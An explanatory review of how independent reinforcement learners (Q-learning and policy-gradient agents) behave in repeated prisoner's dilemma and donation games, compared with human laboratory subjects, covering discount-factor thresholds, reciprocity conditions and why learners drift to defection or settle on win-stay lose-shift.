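# Cooperation and defection in social dilemmas: independent reinforcement learners compared with people

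## Social dilemmas, repeated play and independent learning

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all of them lose when everyone does. Fishing fleets that share one stock and countries that share one atmosphere both face social dilemmas. Since 1950 researchers have studied how people behave in small games built to capture the problem, and more recently computer scientists have put learning programs into the same kinds of games. These programs use reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program (an "agent") tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring it more reward. Agents that each pursue only their own reward often settle on selfish play in games where people keep up at least some cooperation. Explaining this difference first requires knowing what games the agents and the people played, and whether they were the same.

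### Two small games

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Each cell in the table shows the row player's payoff, followed by the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T = 5 (the temptation to defect against a cooperator), R = 3 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff). Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains. Defecting is better whatever the partner does, because it earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But two players who both reason this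 way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing course alone. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in the 1980s, and researchers still use them to study learning agents. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025), for example, places two learners in this game with the same payoffs.

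The donation game, a close relative of the game in the table above, appears in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026). A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b greater than c, while a defector does neither. The payoffs are therefore T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Defecting saves c whatever the partner does, whereas in the table above it gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Theorists like the donation game because a single ratio, c/b, measures how hard cooperation is.

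### Why repetition changes the answer

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The colleagues cooperated in some rounds. John Nash, after whom the Nash equilibrium is named, commented on a draft of the study that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single game, because playing a hundred rounds is a different game.

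In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can answer defection in one round with defection in the next. The strength of this threat depends on whether another round will follow. If both players know that the game lasts exactly a hundred rounds, neither can be punished for defecting in the last one, so both defect there. The threat then has no force in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. In practice, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people in long games of known length behave much like people in games of unknown length until the last few rounds. Theorists avoid the problem of a known last round by assuming that after every round there is some chance δ, the continuation probability, that another follows. The mathematics is almost the same if another round is certain but its payoff counts for only a fraction of this round's.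 Learning agents use this second version, with their discount factor γ as the fraction.

Suppose now that both players follow grim trigger, which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for good. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the arithmetic. Two such players earn 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ). A player who breaks ranks earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever

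γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5.0 and defecting 5.67. At γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. Above the threshold, two entirely selfish players can therefore cooperate indefinitely, because neither would gain by defecting.

Grim trigger is one of four strategies that recur in studies of both people and agents. Each requires a player to remember only the previous round, so it consists of a first move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of that round. The table follows the definitions in *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026). The player's own last move comes first, so "CD" means that the player cooperated and the partner defected.

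| Strategy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Win-stay lose-shift, which some papers call Pavlov, repeats its own last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0).

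The cooperative strategies lead to different outcomes after one player defects by mistake. Between two grim-trigger players, cooperation ends permanently. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect once and then go back to cooperating.

That forgiveness weakens deterrence, because the punishment is milder. Against tit-for-tat, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 7.81 at γ = 0.6, compared with 7.5 from steady cooperation. Garrido-Merchán finds that tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself only when γ is at least 2/3. Win-stay lose-shift deters defection even less. A single defection against it brings 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, but the larger payoff comes first. With any discounting, defecting therefore earns more, so win-stay lose-shift is never a best reply to itself with these payoffs.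 It can be one for patient enough players if the reward for mutual cooperation is slightly higher.

Wolfe and Plotkin reduce the logic of reciprocity in the donation game without discounting to one comparison. They define r as how much more likely a partner is to cooperate after receiving cooperation than after receiving defection, so r is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for always-defect. Each extra unit of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by c and raises it by b times r through the partner's response. A player therefore gains by cooperating more when r is above c/b and by cooperating less when r is below it.

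Both players always defecting remains an equilibrium at every value of δ or γ, because cooperating with a partner who always defects earns 0 instead of 1 and changes nothing later on. The folk theorem shows that, if players are patient enough, practically every pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives both players more than 1 is the outcome of some equilibrium. These pairs include 3 each, but also 4.3 for one player and 1.01 for the other. Garrido-Merchán therefore warns that the sentence "the agents reached an equilibrium" conveys almost nothing about this game.

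Economists have long criticized the theory of infinitely repeated games for making no sharp predictions, since patient players may either cooperate or defect in equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) start from this criticism in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, and their later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), turns to experiments to find out what people do. Theory leaves much the same question open for learning agents. Which equilibrium they reach, if any, depends on how they learn.

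### How a single agent learns

At each step an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by the discount factor γ to the power t. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides the methods for finding such a policy into those that estimate how valuable each action is and those that adjust the policy directly.

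Q-learning is the standard method of the value-estimating kind. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, its running estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking a in s and acting well afterwards. When it takes action a, receives reward r and finds itself in a new state s′, it revises that one number:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

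The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. In a prisoner's dilemma where the agent remembers one round, there are four states (CC, CD, DC and DD) and two actions, so the agent learns only eight numbers. For example, it might value defecting after a round of mutual cooperation at 20. If it then defects while the partner cooperates, it earns 5 and the new state is DC, where it values its best action at 18. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.15, the bracket comes to 5 + 16.2 = 21.2, and the estimate moves from 20 to 20.18.

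An agent that always took the action with the higher estimated value might never learn that the other action was better. Agents therefore explore by picking an action at random with some probability ε, which designers usually reduce during training. In Kasberger and colleagues' experiments, ε starts near 1 and decays towards zero. When there are too many states to list in a table, as when the input is a screen full of pixels, a deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network.

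Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values as the source of decisions. The policy itself has adjustable parameters θ, which might be four probabilities of cooperating (one for each state) or the millions of weights of a neural network. Training nudges θ in the direction that raises expected reward J, and that direction is

∇J(θ) = E [ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and E denotes an average over the agent's experience. Roughly, an action that led to more reward than its alternatives becomes more likely. REINFORCE, the oldest version, estimates the average from the rewards of whole games. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular later version, also limits how far one update can move the policy. Both kinds of method are local and incremental. The agent never works out an equilibrium; it only shifts towards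 whatever has lately been paying.

### When the partner is learning too

The simplest way to train several agents together is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own copy of such an algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. Each agent updates from its own reward alone and does not account for how the others react to it.

This approach is sound as long as the other players' strategies don't change. Garrido-Merchán shows that an agent facing a fixed tit-for-tat player has a single-agent problem with two states, because tit-for-tat copies the agent's last move. Standard methods solve this problem exactly, and at γ = 0.6 they find the alternating strategy described above. Q-learning's estimates have been proven to converge to the right values in problems of this kind under suitable conditions.

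The proof holds only if the problem stays fixed, and it changes when the partner is also learning. Two agents at the start of training are both exploring, so they play more or less at random. Against a partner who cooperates half the time at random, cooperating earns 1.5 per round on average and defecting earns 3, and nothing the agent does affects the partner's next move, so the agent is right to learn to defect. If the partner later starts to reciprocate, defecting may no longer be the best choice, but the agent still has estimates based on the partner's earlier random play. If the agent then changes how it plays, it changes the partner's problem in turn. Researchers call this kind of environment non-stationary.

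How serious a defect this is depends on what the agents are for. Du and colleagues list it among the main obstacles to getting agents to work together. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls it "a feature, not a bug". That paper aimed to study how self-interested learners affect one another, not to design better ones. Real environments where many creatures adapt are also non-stationary. The paper describes independence as a kind of bounded rationality, in which no agent reasons about how the others learn.

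Cooperation also depends on the agents' memory and discount factor. An agent with no memory of earlier rounds cannot represent tit-for-tat or grim trigger, so the only equilibrium for two such agents is mutual defection. Even grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation at a discount factor (γ) of 0.4, which is below the threshold of one half. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a reported cooperation rate reflects the agents' memory and discount factor at least as much as the learning rule. He adds that an experimenter who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 has mostly rediscovered this threshold. That seems right, and it applies to many comparisons between algorithms.

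### Dilemmas that unfold over many actions

People in a laboratory game can cooperate by pressing a button, but cooperation outside the laboratory is more complicated. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) point out in a companion article, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, that cooperating and defecting may each take a long and difficult sequence of actions, which an agent has to learn first. The framework for such cases is the Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted, and a separate reward for each agent. A Markov game with only one agent is the ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and one with only one state is a small game like the prisoner's dilemma, played repeatedly. Often each agent sees only the part of the world near it.

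To say when a Markov game is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues borrow the four payoffs of the small games and require that

- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear.

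A player may defect out of greed, to gain more from a partner who cooperates, or out of fear that the partner might defect. The prisoner's dilemma gives players both reasons. Chicken (in the version with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1, P = 0) has only greed, and Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0) has only fear. This notion of a social dilemma is broader than the one at the start because it includes Stag Hunt, where a player who trusts the partner to cooperate has nothing to gain by defecting.

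In a Markov game, the four payoffs belong to whole policies. The researchers choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks its rival in the fruit-gathering game they built for the purpose. Policies that score below one threshold count as cooperative, those that score above a second threshold count as defecting, and some may fall in between. Pairs of policies then play each other, and their long-run rewards give the values of R, S, T and P. If these values satisfy the inequalities, the game is a sequential social dilemma. Researchers therefore determine by measurement whether a simulated world contains a dilemma, and the result can depend on which policies they used.

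### People in the laboratory

Behavioural game theory is the experimental study of how people play games. By convention, subjects play for real money at computers and do not learn who their partner is. The experimenter tells them all the rules, including the payoffs and, in repeated games, the chance of another round. Dal Bó and Fréchette had students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with a new random partner for every game, to see how behaviour changed with experience. Kasberger and colleagues called the two options "A" and "B" in their instructions, which never mentioned cooperation, and gave subjects a short quiz on the payoffs and the chance that the game would end.

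In theory, this matches the problem the agents face, with δ in place of γ. The match holds only if people are risk-neutral and care only about the points they earn. For a subject who dislikes exploiting a stranger, the real payoffs differ from the points on the screen, which cannot happen for an agent that sees only its own reward.

The agents had far more practice than the people. Kasberger and colleagues' 240 subjects made 43,950 choices, about 183 each. Their Q-learners trained in pairs until neither had changed its policy for 100 million rounds, or until they reached a billion rounds. Leibo and colleagues trained their agents for 40 million steps. Kasberger and colleagues also measured the agents' cooperation rate after training, when learning had stopped, whereas their rate for people includes the rounds in which the subjects were still learning.

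However, people bring a lifetime of dealing with other people. They can guess a stranger's intentions from one or two moves, and many start out expecting cooperation to be worth trying. The Q-learner starts with a table of nearly identical numbers and learns alongside a single partner that is equally untrained. A person's 180 rounds are therefore not directly comparable to an agent's billion, and it is hard to say which player is more experienced.

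Human subjects also receive instructions, which Q-learners do not. A subject who has read that there is a 95 percent chance of another round can see before choosing that an early defection might reduce later payoffs. A Q-learner has the 0.95 built into its update rule, but it learns the payoffs only by receiving them and is never told that there is another player.

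## Why policy-gradient learners drift to defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A policy-gradient learner raises the probability of whichever action has been earning more. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can earn more only if it makes the partner more likely to cooperate later, and at the start of training the partner's actions do not yet depend on what the learner did before. Two such learners therefore usually end up defecting, even when the discount factor γ is high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

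### The gain from a single round

Take the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and suppose the partner cooperates with probability p. Cooperating earns 3p on average. Defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), which is 1 + 4p. The immediate gain from cooperating instead of defecting is therefore

3p − (1 + 4p) = −(1 + p).

This is negative for every value of p. It is −1 against a partner who always defects, −1.5 against one who cooperates half the time at random, and −2 against one who always cooperates. The learner therefore gains more from defecting when its partner is more cooperative, as long as the partner's cooperation does not depend on what the learner does.

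A learner with a single adjustable parameter θ might cooperate with probability x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of its expected payoff with respect to θ is −x(1 − x)(1 + p), where p is the partner's probability of cooperating. If both players start with a cooperation probability of 0.5, the slope is −0.25 × 1.5 = −0.375. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes θ from 0 to −0.0375 and x from 0.5 to about 0.491. The partner takes the same step. The next slope is slightly closer to zero but still negative, and every later slope is negative too.

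Playing more rounds changes nothing for agents without memory. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, proved this for a population of agents that each cooperate with some probability x regardless of what happened before. Their payoffs are those of a donation game with a constant added. Cooperating costs c in each round and has no effect on anyone's later moves, so over H rounds it loses Hc. With a learning rate of α, the average path of learning is

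dx/dt = −2αHc x²(1 − x)².

The population converges to pure defection from any initial spread of cooperation rates, whether agents keep one partner throughout or meet a random new one each round.

### What the partner's reply is worth

Agents that remember the last round can do better, at least in principle. Suppose that in the donation game the partner cooperates with probability p after receiving cooperation and with probability q after receiving defection. (The partner in the single-round calculation is the special case p = q.) Cooperating now costs c. It also raises the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round by p − q, and that cooperation is worth b, discounted by γ. Cooperating therefore pays only if

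γ(p − q) > c/b.

Later rounds do not alter this condition. If the learner also reciprocates, the partner's extra cooperation leads the learner to cooperate more in the next round, which again lowers its payoff by c and prompts another reply from the partner. Each further cycle repeats the same comparison on a smaller scale, so the total has the same sign as the first cycle. This is the discounted version of the condition Wolfe and Plotkin derived, with their r equal to p − q.

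With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, p − q must be above 0.37. A tit-for-tat partner has p − q = 1, well above this threshold. A partner who plays at random has p − q = 0, so each act of cooperation towards it loses a point. Untrained agents usually start close to random play, with roughly even odds of cooperating in every state. If p and q were instead drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average difference would still be zero, and only about 20 percent of partners would be above 0.37.

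Wolfe and Plotkin calculated the slopes for a learner facing a population of such random partners, with c equal to half of b. The slopes for both p and q are negative whatever the learner's strategy. Even a learner that started as a near-perfect tit-for-tat player would gain by reciprocating less.

### Defection outruns reciprocity

The learners could still escape if they became reciprocal before they stopped cooperating, but the equations show why pairs seldom do. While the partner's p − q is below c/b, learning pushes both p and q down. The push on p is proportional to how often the partner cooperates, because p matters only after the partner has cooperated, and the push on q is proportional to how often the partner defects. As defection spreads, q falls faster than p, and p − q grows as a by-product.

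With b = 3, c = 1 and no discounting, reciprocity stops growing just below the 0.33 that would make cooperation worthwhile. Two identical learners that start at p = q = 0.5 reach q = 0 when p has fallen to about 0.29. Their reciprocity peaks at this point, also at about 0.29, and by then neither learner cooperates at all. Neither can gain from a small change. Raising p has no effect because the partner never cooperates first, and a learner that raises q lowers its own payoff because the partner reciprocates too little.

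In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) tested whether selfish learners can escape always-defect. Each learner remembers only the previous round. It compares its current strategy with a slightly altered one and switches if the altered one would earn a higher payoff. When both learners started at always-defect, they never left it at any tested ratio of benefit (b) to cost (c). *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), however, describes how Q-learners can move from always-defect to win-stay lose-shift.

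Learning rates can decide the outcome in a large group. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners, each updating against all the others. When every learner had the same learning rate, the population ended at always-defect. When the rates varied from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, it ended at generous tit-for-tat, which nearly always returns cooperation and here forgives about half of all defections. The fast learners still moved quickly towards defection. But some slow learners had started with a high probability of returning cooperation (p) and still had it after forgiveness had collapsed throughout the population. There were enough of them to make cooperation advantageous again.

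The researchers then switched the learning rates at the moment of that collapse. The varied population still reached cooperation when given equal (and low enough) rates from then on, and the uniform population still did not when given varied rates. The outcome depended on how much reciprocity remained after the early phase.

### The early experiments and what followed

Two experiments, from 2017 and 2018, showed that modern policy-gradient learners drift to defection. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) varied the payoffs to see how favourable a game had to be before learners cooperated. Each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator got w, and the cooperator lost 1.5w. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever w is above 1. The game had a 5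 percent chance of ending after each round, so the continuation probability δ was 0.95.

The agents learned by REINFORCE and remembered one round, which is enough to play tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The researchers started each game as if both players had just cooperated, which they called the most optimistic possible setup. According to the formula (T − R)/(T − P), two grim-trigger players could have sustained cooperation at any w up to 20.

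The agents cooperated robustly only when cooperating was the better choice whatever the partner did, so the game was no longer a dilemma. The paper is inconsistent about when this happens. According to the text, w must be below 0, but according to a figure caption, cooperation is already dominant at w = 0.5. With a loss of 0.75 for the lone cooperator, the game at w = 0.5 would be a Stag Hunt, where defecting is still the better reply to a defector. This inconsistency does not affect the finding that no true prisoner's dilemma produced robust cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich add that people in the laboratory do find cooperative strategies with parameters in this range.

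Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, ran the other experiment as a baseline for their own algorithm, which takes the partner's learning into account. Their "naive learners" are independent policy-gradient learners. Each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator −3. The agents remembered only the previous round, and the discount factor was 0.96.

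Over 50 training runs, the naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the reward for constant mutual defection. Foerster and colleagues nevertheless put the frequency of tit-for-tat at about 20 percent. If a fifth of the pairs had settled into mutual tit-for-tat, the average reward would have been about −1.8. Most of the play counted as tit-for-tat must therefore have been defection, which is how tit-for-tat responds to a defector.

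Both experiments used tiny policies, and neither reported many runs by the standards of later work. Subsequent studies have reproduced the drift on a larger scale and shown that it has exceptions:

- Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, again found mutual defection between independent policy-gradient learners. They attribute it to the same two motives, greed and fear, that Leibo and colleagues distinguish.
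- McAvoy and colleagues started 100,000 pairs of selfish learners from random strategies, with b = 2 and c = 1. About 6 percent ended in mutual cooperation and a smaller share in alternating cooperation, while the overwhelming majority defected.
- Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, found that ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation in 8 of 100 runs.

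*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) calls the cooperative equilibria "notoriously hard to converge to" for self-interested learners. A pair of agents can reach them if it starts with the right initial policies, but most pairs don't start with those policies.

### Separating the causes

Researchers have blamed several features of independent learning for the drift to defection. These features often occur together, but some experiments remove one while leaving others in place.

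The best-supported cause is that the partner is unresponsive at the start. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the effect of responsiveness in Coins, a game in which two players collect coloured coins on a small grid. A player earns 1 for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Two selfish learners ended up taking every coin. The researchers then replaced one learner with a "teacher" whose policy never changed. When the teacher always cooperated, the selfish learner learned to exploit it. When the teacher always played selfishly, the learner again learned to take every coin, though more slowly. But when the teacher cooperated and responded to cheating by defecting for a while, the learner learned to cooperate. Since all three teachers had fixed policies, the different results came from how the teachers responded to the learner.

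Those results also limit how much of the defection can be explained by the partner changing as it learns. Fixing the partner's policy produced cooperation only when the partner also reciprocated. Foerster and colleagues nonetheless regard treating the partner as a static part of the environment as a well-known shortcoming of independent learning, and later evidence partly supports them. Shcherbinin and colleagues added two corrections to policy gradient, separately and together. Accounting for how an agent's current policy affects its own future learning left cooperation at 8 percent, while accounting for how it affects the partner's future learning raised cooperation to 32 percent. Using both corrections gave 37 percent, which is not clearly different from 32 percent with 100 runs.

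The correction for the partner's learning accounts for changes in the partner's behavior, but it also rewards an agent for steering those changes to its own advantage. The experiment therefore shows that agents do worse when they ignore their influence on each other, but not that the partner's changes would harm an agent that had no influence over them. When the researchers tried the same corrections with neural-network policies, the benefit disappeared and the agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma ended up defecting.

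Exploration might do damage in a different way, because a random defection provokes a reciprocating partner to retaliate. Two tit-for-tat players who each make rare mistakes cooperate in only about half of all rounds in the long run. This makes cooperation less valuable, but usually not worse than defecting. A tit-for-tat partner that acts at random with probability ε has p − q = 1 − ε. In the game with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, ε would have to exceed 0.63 before defecting became the better choice. Learners typically explore that much only early in training, when their behavior is hard to distinguish from that of an unresponsive partner.

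The evidence on exploration is indirect. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, every agent makes a small share of random moves, 0.1 percent at the extremes. With these mistakes, the population with varied learning rates cooperated and the one with equal rates defected, so the mistakes did not decide the outcome. Adding a little random noise to the learning updates led even the equal-rate population to cooperate, although an isolated pair with the same kind of noise still ended in mutual defection. These results do not rule out that much heavier exploration later in training could harm cooperation.

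Policy-gradient learners defect in this game even when they assign credit perfectly, so slow credit assignment is not needed to explain their defection. The reward for cooperating arrives at least one round late and depends on the partner's random choice, so an agent learning from sampled games might fail to connect it with the action that caused it. Foerster and colleagues ran their naive learners both with gradients estimated from sampled games and with exact gradients calculated from both players' policies, which fully count every delayed consequence. Both versions averaged −1.98 per round. The selfish learners of McAvoy and colleagues also compared exact expected payoffs, and most of them defected too. Poor credit assignment may still slow learning in larger games. The exact gradient is the correct direction for an agent to change if its partner stays as it is, and early in training that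 direction is toward defection.

### Would a higher discount factor be enough?

Short-sightedness may partly explain why these agents drift to defection. The benefits of reciprocity come in later rounds, so an agent that gives those rounds more weight should be more likely to learn it. No pair can sustain cooperation when the discount factor is below the grim-trigger threshold, which in the donation game is c/b, where c is what the donor gives up and b is what the recipient gains.

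Above that threshold, a higher γ does little. It multiplies p − q, so it has no effect when p − q is zero. Raising γ from 0.9 to 1 lowers the required p − q from 0.37 to 0.33. If p and q are equally likely to take any value, that raises the share of partners worth cooperating with from about 20 to about 22 percent. Foerster and colleagues used a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, apart from a constant added to every payoff. Their γ of 0.96 required a p − q above 0.52, and a γ of 1 would have required one above 0.50.

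Experiments and proofs with discount factors at or near 1 agree with this. McAvoy and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 when they found that 6 percent of pairs cooperated. Wolfe and Plotkin used long-run average payoffs, with no discounting, and their equal-rate population still ended up at always-defect. The proof by Russell and colleagues also assumes a discount factor of 1, though their memoryless agents could not have reciprocated at any discount factor.

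Greater patience can also make training harder. Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted to repeat their teacher experiment in a version of the video game Pong. The threat of retaliation would work there only if agents discounted the future very little, but the learning algorithm became unstable with so little discounting, so the researchers gave up.

Changing the payoffs has a much larger effect than changing γ when it is already high. If b is ten times c, a learner with γ = 0.9 needs a p − q of only 0.11 to gain from cooperating. McAvoy and colleagues found that selfish pairs cooperated more often as the ratio of b to c rose, but cooperated with high probability only when the ratio was substantial.

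## Q-learners that learn to cooperate, in the prisoner's dilemma and in pricing

Policy-gradient learners mostly learn to defect because their partners do not reciprocate when training begins. Q-learners start with equally unresponsive partners, yet pairs of them often end up cooperating, and in simulated markets they learn to keep prices high. A Q-learner keeps its estimates for actions it has stopped taking, so if the reward from its preferred action falls, it can return to an abandoned action whose old estimate is now higher.

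### The 1996 experiments

Sandholm and Crites (1996) tested a range of Q-learners in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Later papers often cite them only for finding defection, which is accurate for the learners with no memory of earlier rounds. Those learners never reached mutual cooperation, and no cooperative equilibrium existed for them.

The other learners differed in how many past rounds they saw, how long they explored, and whether they kept their estimates in a table or in a recurrent neural network, which can in principle carry information forward from any earlier round. All of them learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat partner, which for a patient enough learner means steady cooperation. They all had more trouble against another Q-learner, because the partner's behaviour kept changing and neither side started with a bias towards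 cooperation. The learners that saw more past rounds, used tables and explored for longer did best.

### Three policies that can sustain themselves

If two Q-learners that remember one round follow the same policy for long enough, each learner's estimates settle at what the actions earn against that policy. The policy is a fixed point if, after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, the action it prescribes has the higher estimate. Otherwise the learners move away from it. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* lists three fixed points that treat both players alike: always-defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift.

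Tit-for-tat is missing because it prescribes different actions in two situations where the same action is best. The learner has just cooperated in both CC and CD, so a tit-for-tat partner will cooperate next in either case, and the learner faces the same future. Yet tit-for-tat prescribes cooperation after CC and defection after CD. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the donation game the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate if γ is above c/b and to always defect if it is below.

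This is consistent with Garrido-Merchán's result that tit-for-tat can be a best reply to itself. Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating never reach CD, so having a bad plan for CD does not lower their payoffs. A Q-learner that explores does reach CD, and there it learns that retaliating earns less than forgiving.

### From always-defect to win-stay lose-shift

The same paper proves that Q-learners can move from always-defect to win-stay lose-shift. The proof assumes a strict form of self-play, in which both players choose their actions from one shared table of estimates. They start just after a round of mutual defection, with estimates that favour defection in every state. In the simplest version of the proof, they never explore.

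A donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 illustrates the route. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each player 0. The discount factor γ is 0.6 and the learning rate α is 0.1. The starting values below satisfy the conditions of the proof, and the later columns follow from the Q-learning update rule.

| Estimated value | At the start | After 17 rounds | After 25 rounds |
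|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate after DD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.07 |
| Defect after DD | 2.00 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Cooperate after CC | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Defect after CC | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| **Policy** | Always-defect | Lose-shift | Win-stay lose-shift |

For the first 17 rounds both players defect and earn nothing. Their estimate for defecting after DD shrinks by 4 percent a round until it falls below 1, the unchanged estimate for cooperating, so both cooperate in round 18. Their policy is now lose-shift, which cooperates only after mutual defection. Because they still prefer to defect after CC, they alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. Each joint defection after CC earns 0, which lowers the estimate of 4 for defecting there. After four of them it is below 3, the estimate for cooperating, and from round 26 the players cooperate in every round. They would still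 defect after CD or DC, because they have never visited those states, so their policy is now win-stay lose-shift.

The starting estimates have to be optimistic, meaning higher than the actions are worth given how the players currently behave. If the estimate for cooperating after DD started below 0, the value of permanent mutual defection, the players would never try cooperation. The estimate for cooperating after CC has to start between 1.875 and 5, the value of permanent cooperation. If the players alternate between CC and DD forever, the estimate for defecting after CC settles at 1.875, so they would never stop alternating if the estimate for cooperating after CC started at 1.5.

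Training the learner against a random player first can give it roughly suitable values. A random partner cooperates half the time, so the learner gives both actions higher values than they have between two defectors. One deep Q-network was trained for 500 iterations against a random player and then against itself while exploration fell from 50 to 1 percent. It reached win-stay lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations.

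Early random play teaches both kinds of learner to defect, but it also leaves the Q-learner with an estimate of the value of cooperation. When the partner starts defecting too, the Q-learner's estimate for defection falls, while its estimate for cooperation stays the same. A policy-gradient learner has no such estimate to act on.

The shared table makes the proof much easier. Without exploration, the two players always make the same move, so neither is exploited by cooperating alone during the switch. Two learners with separate tables would rarely switch in the same round. The researchers call the shared table the major limitation of their analysis, and they cite simulations in which learners with separate tables move between strategies but play win-stay lose-shift most of the time.

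A second theorem covers players that explore. If the exploration rate ε and the learning rate α are both small, the players reach either win-stay lose-shift or lose-shift with high probability. Lose-shift players cooperate only every other round, so the theorem doesn't guarantee constant cooperation. In simulations with 100 runs for each setting, smaller values of ε and α made cooperation more likely, and at ε = 0.2 the players didn't learn to cooperate in any run.

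### How patient the learners must be

Geng and colleagues derived the discount factors at which each cooperative policy is stable, meaning that learners close to it return to it. In the donation game, with little exploration, grim trigger requires γ > c/b and win-stay lose-shift requires γ > c/(b − c).

The second condition comes from comparing payoffs over two rounds. Against a win-stay lose-shift partner, a player who defects once earns b in the first round and 0 in the second, when both defect, and then cooperation resumes. A player who keeps cooperating earns b − c in both rounds. Cooperating is better if (b − c)(1 + γ) > b, which rearranges to the condition above.

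With b = 3 and c = 1, the thresholds for γ are 1/3 for grim trigger and 1/2 for win-stay lose-shift. At γ = 0.4, two rounds of cooperation are worth 2.8 and a defection is worth 3, so win-stay lose-shift is unstable. Grim trigger is still stable, because permanent cooperation is worth 3.33 and a single defection followed by nothing is worth 3. At γ = 0.6, two rounds of cooperation are worth 3.2, and both policies are stable.

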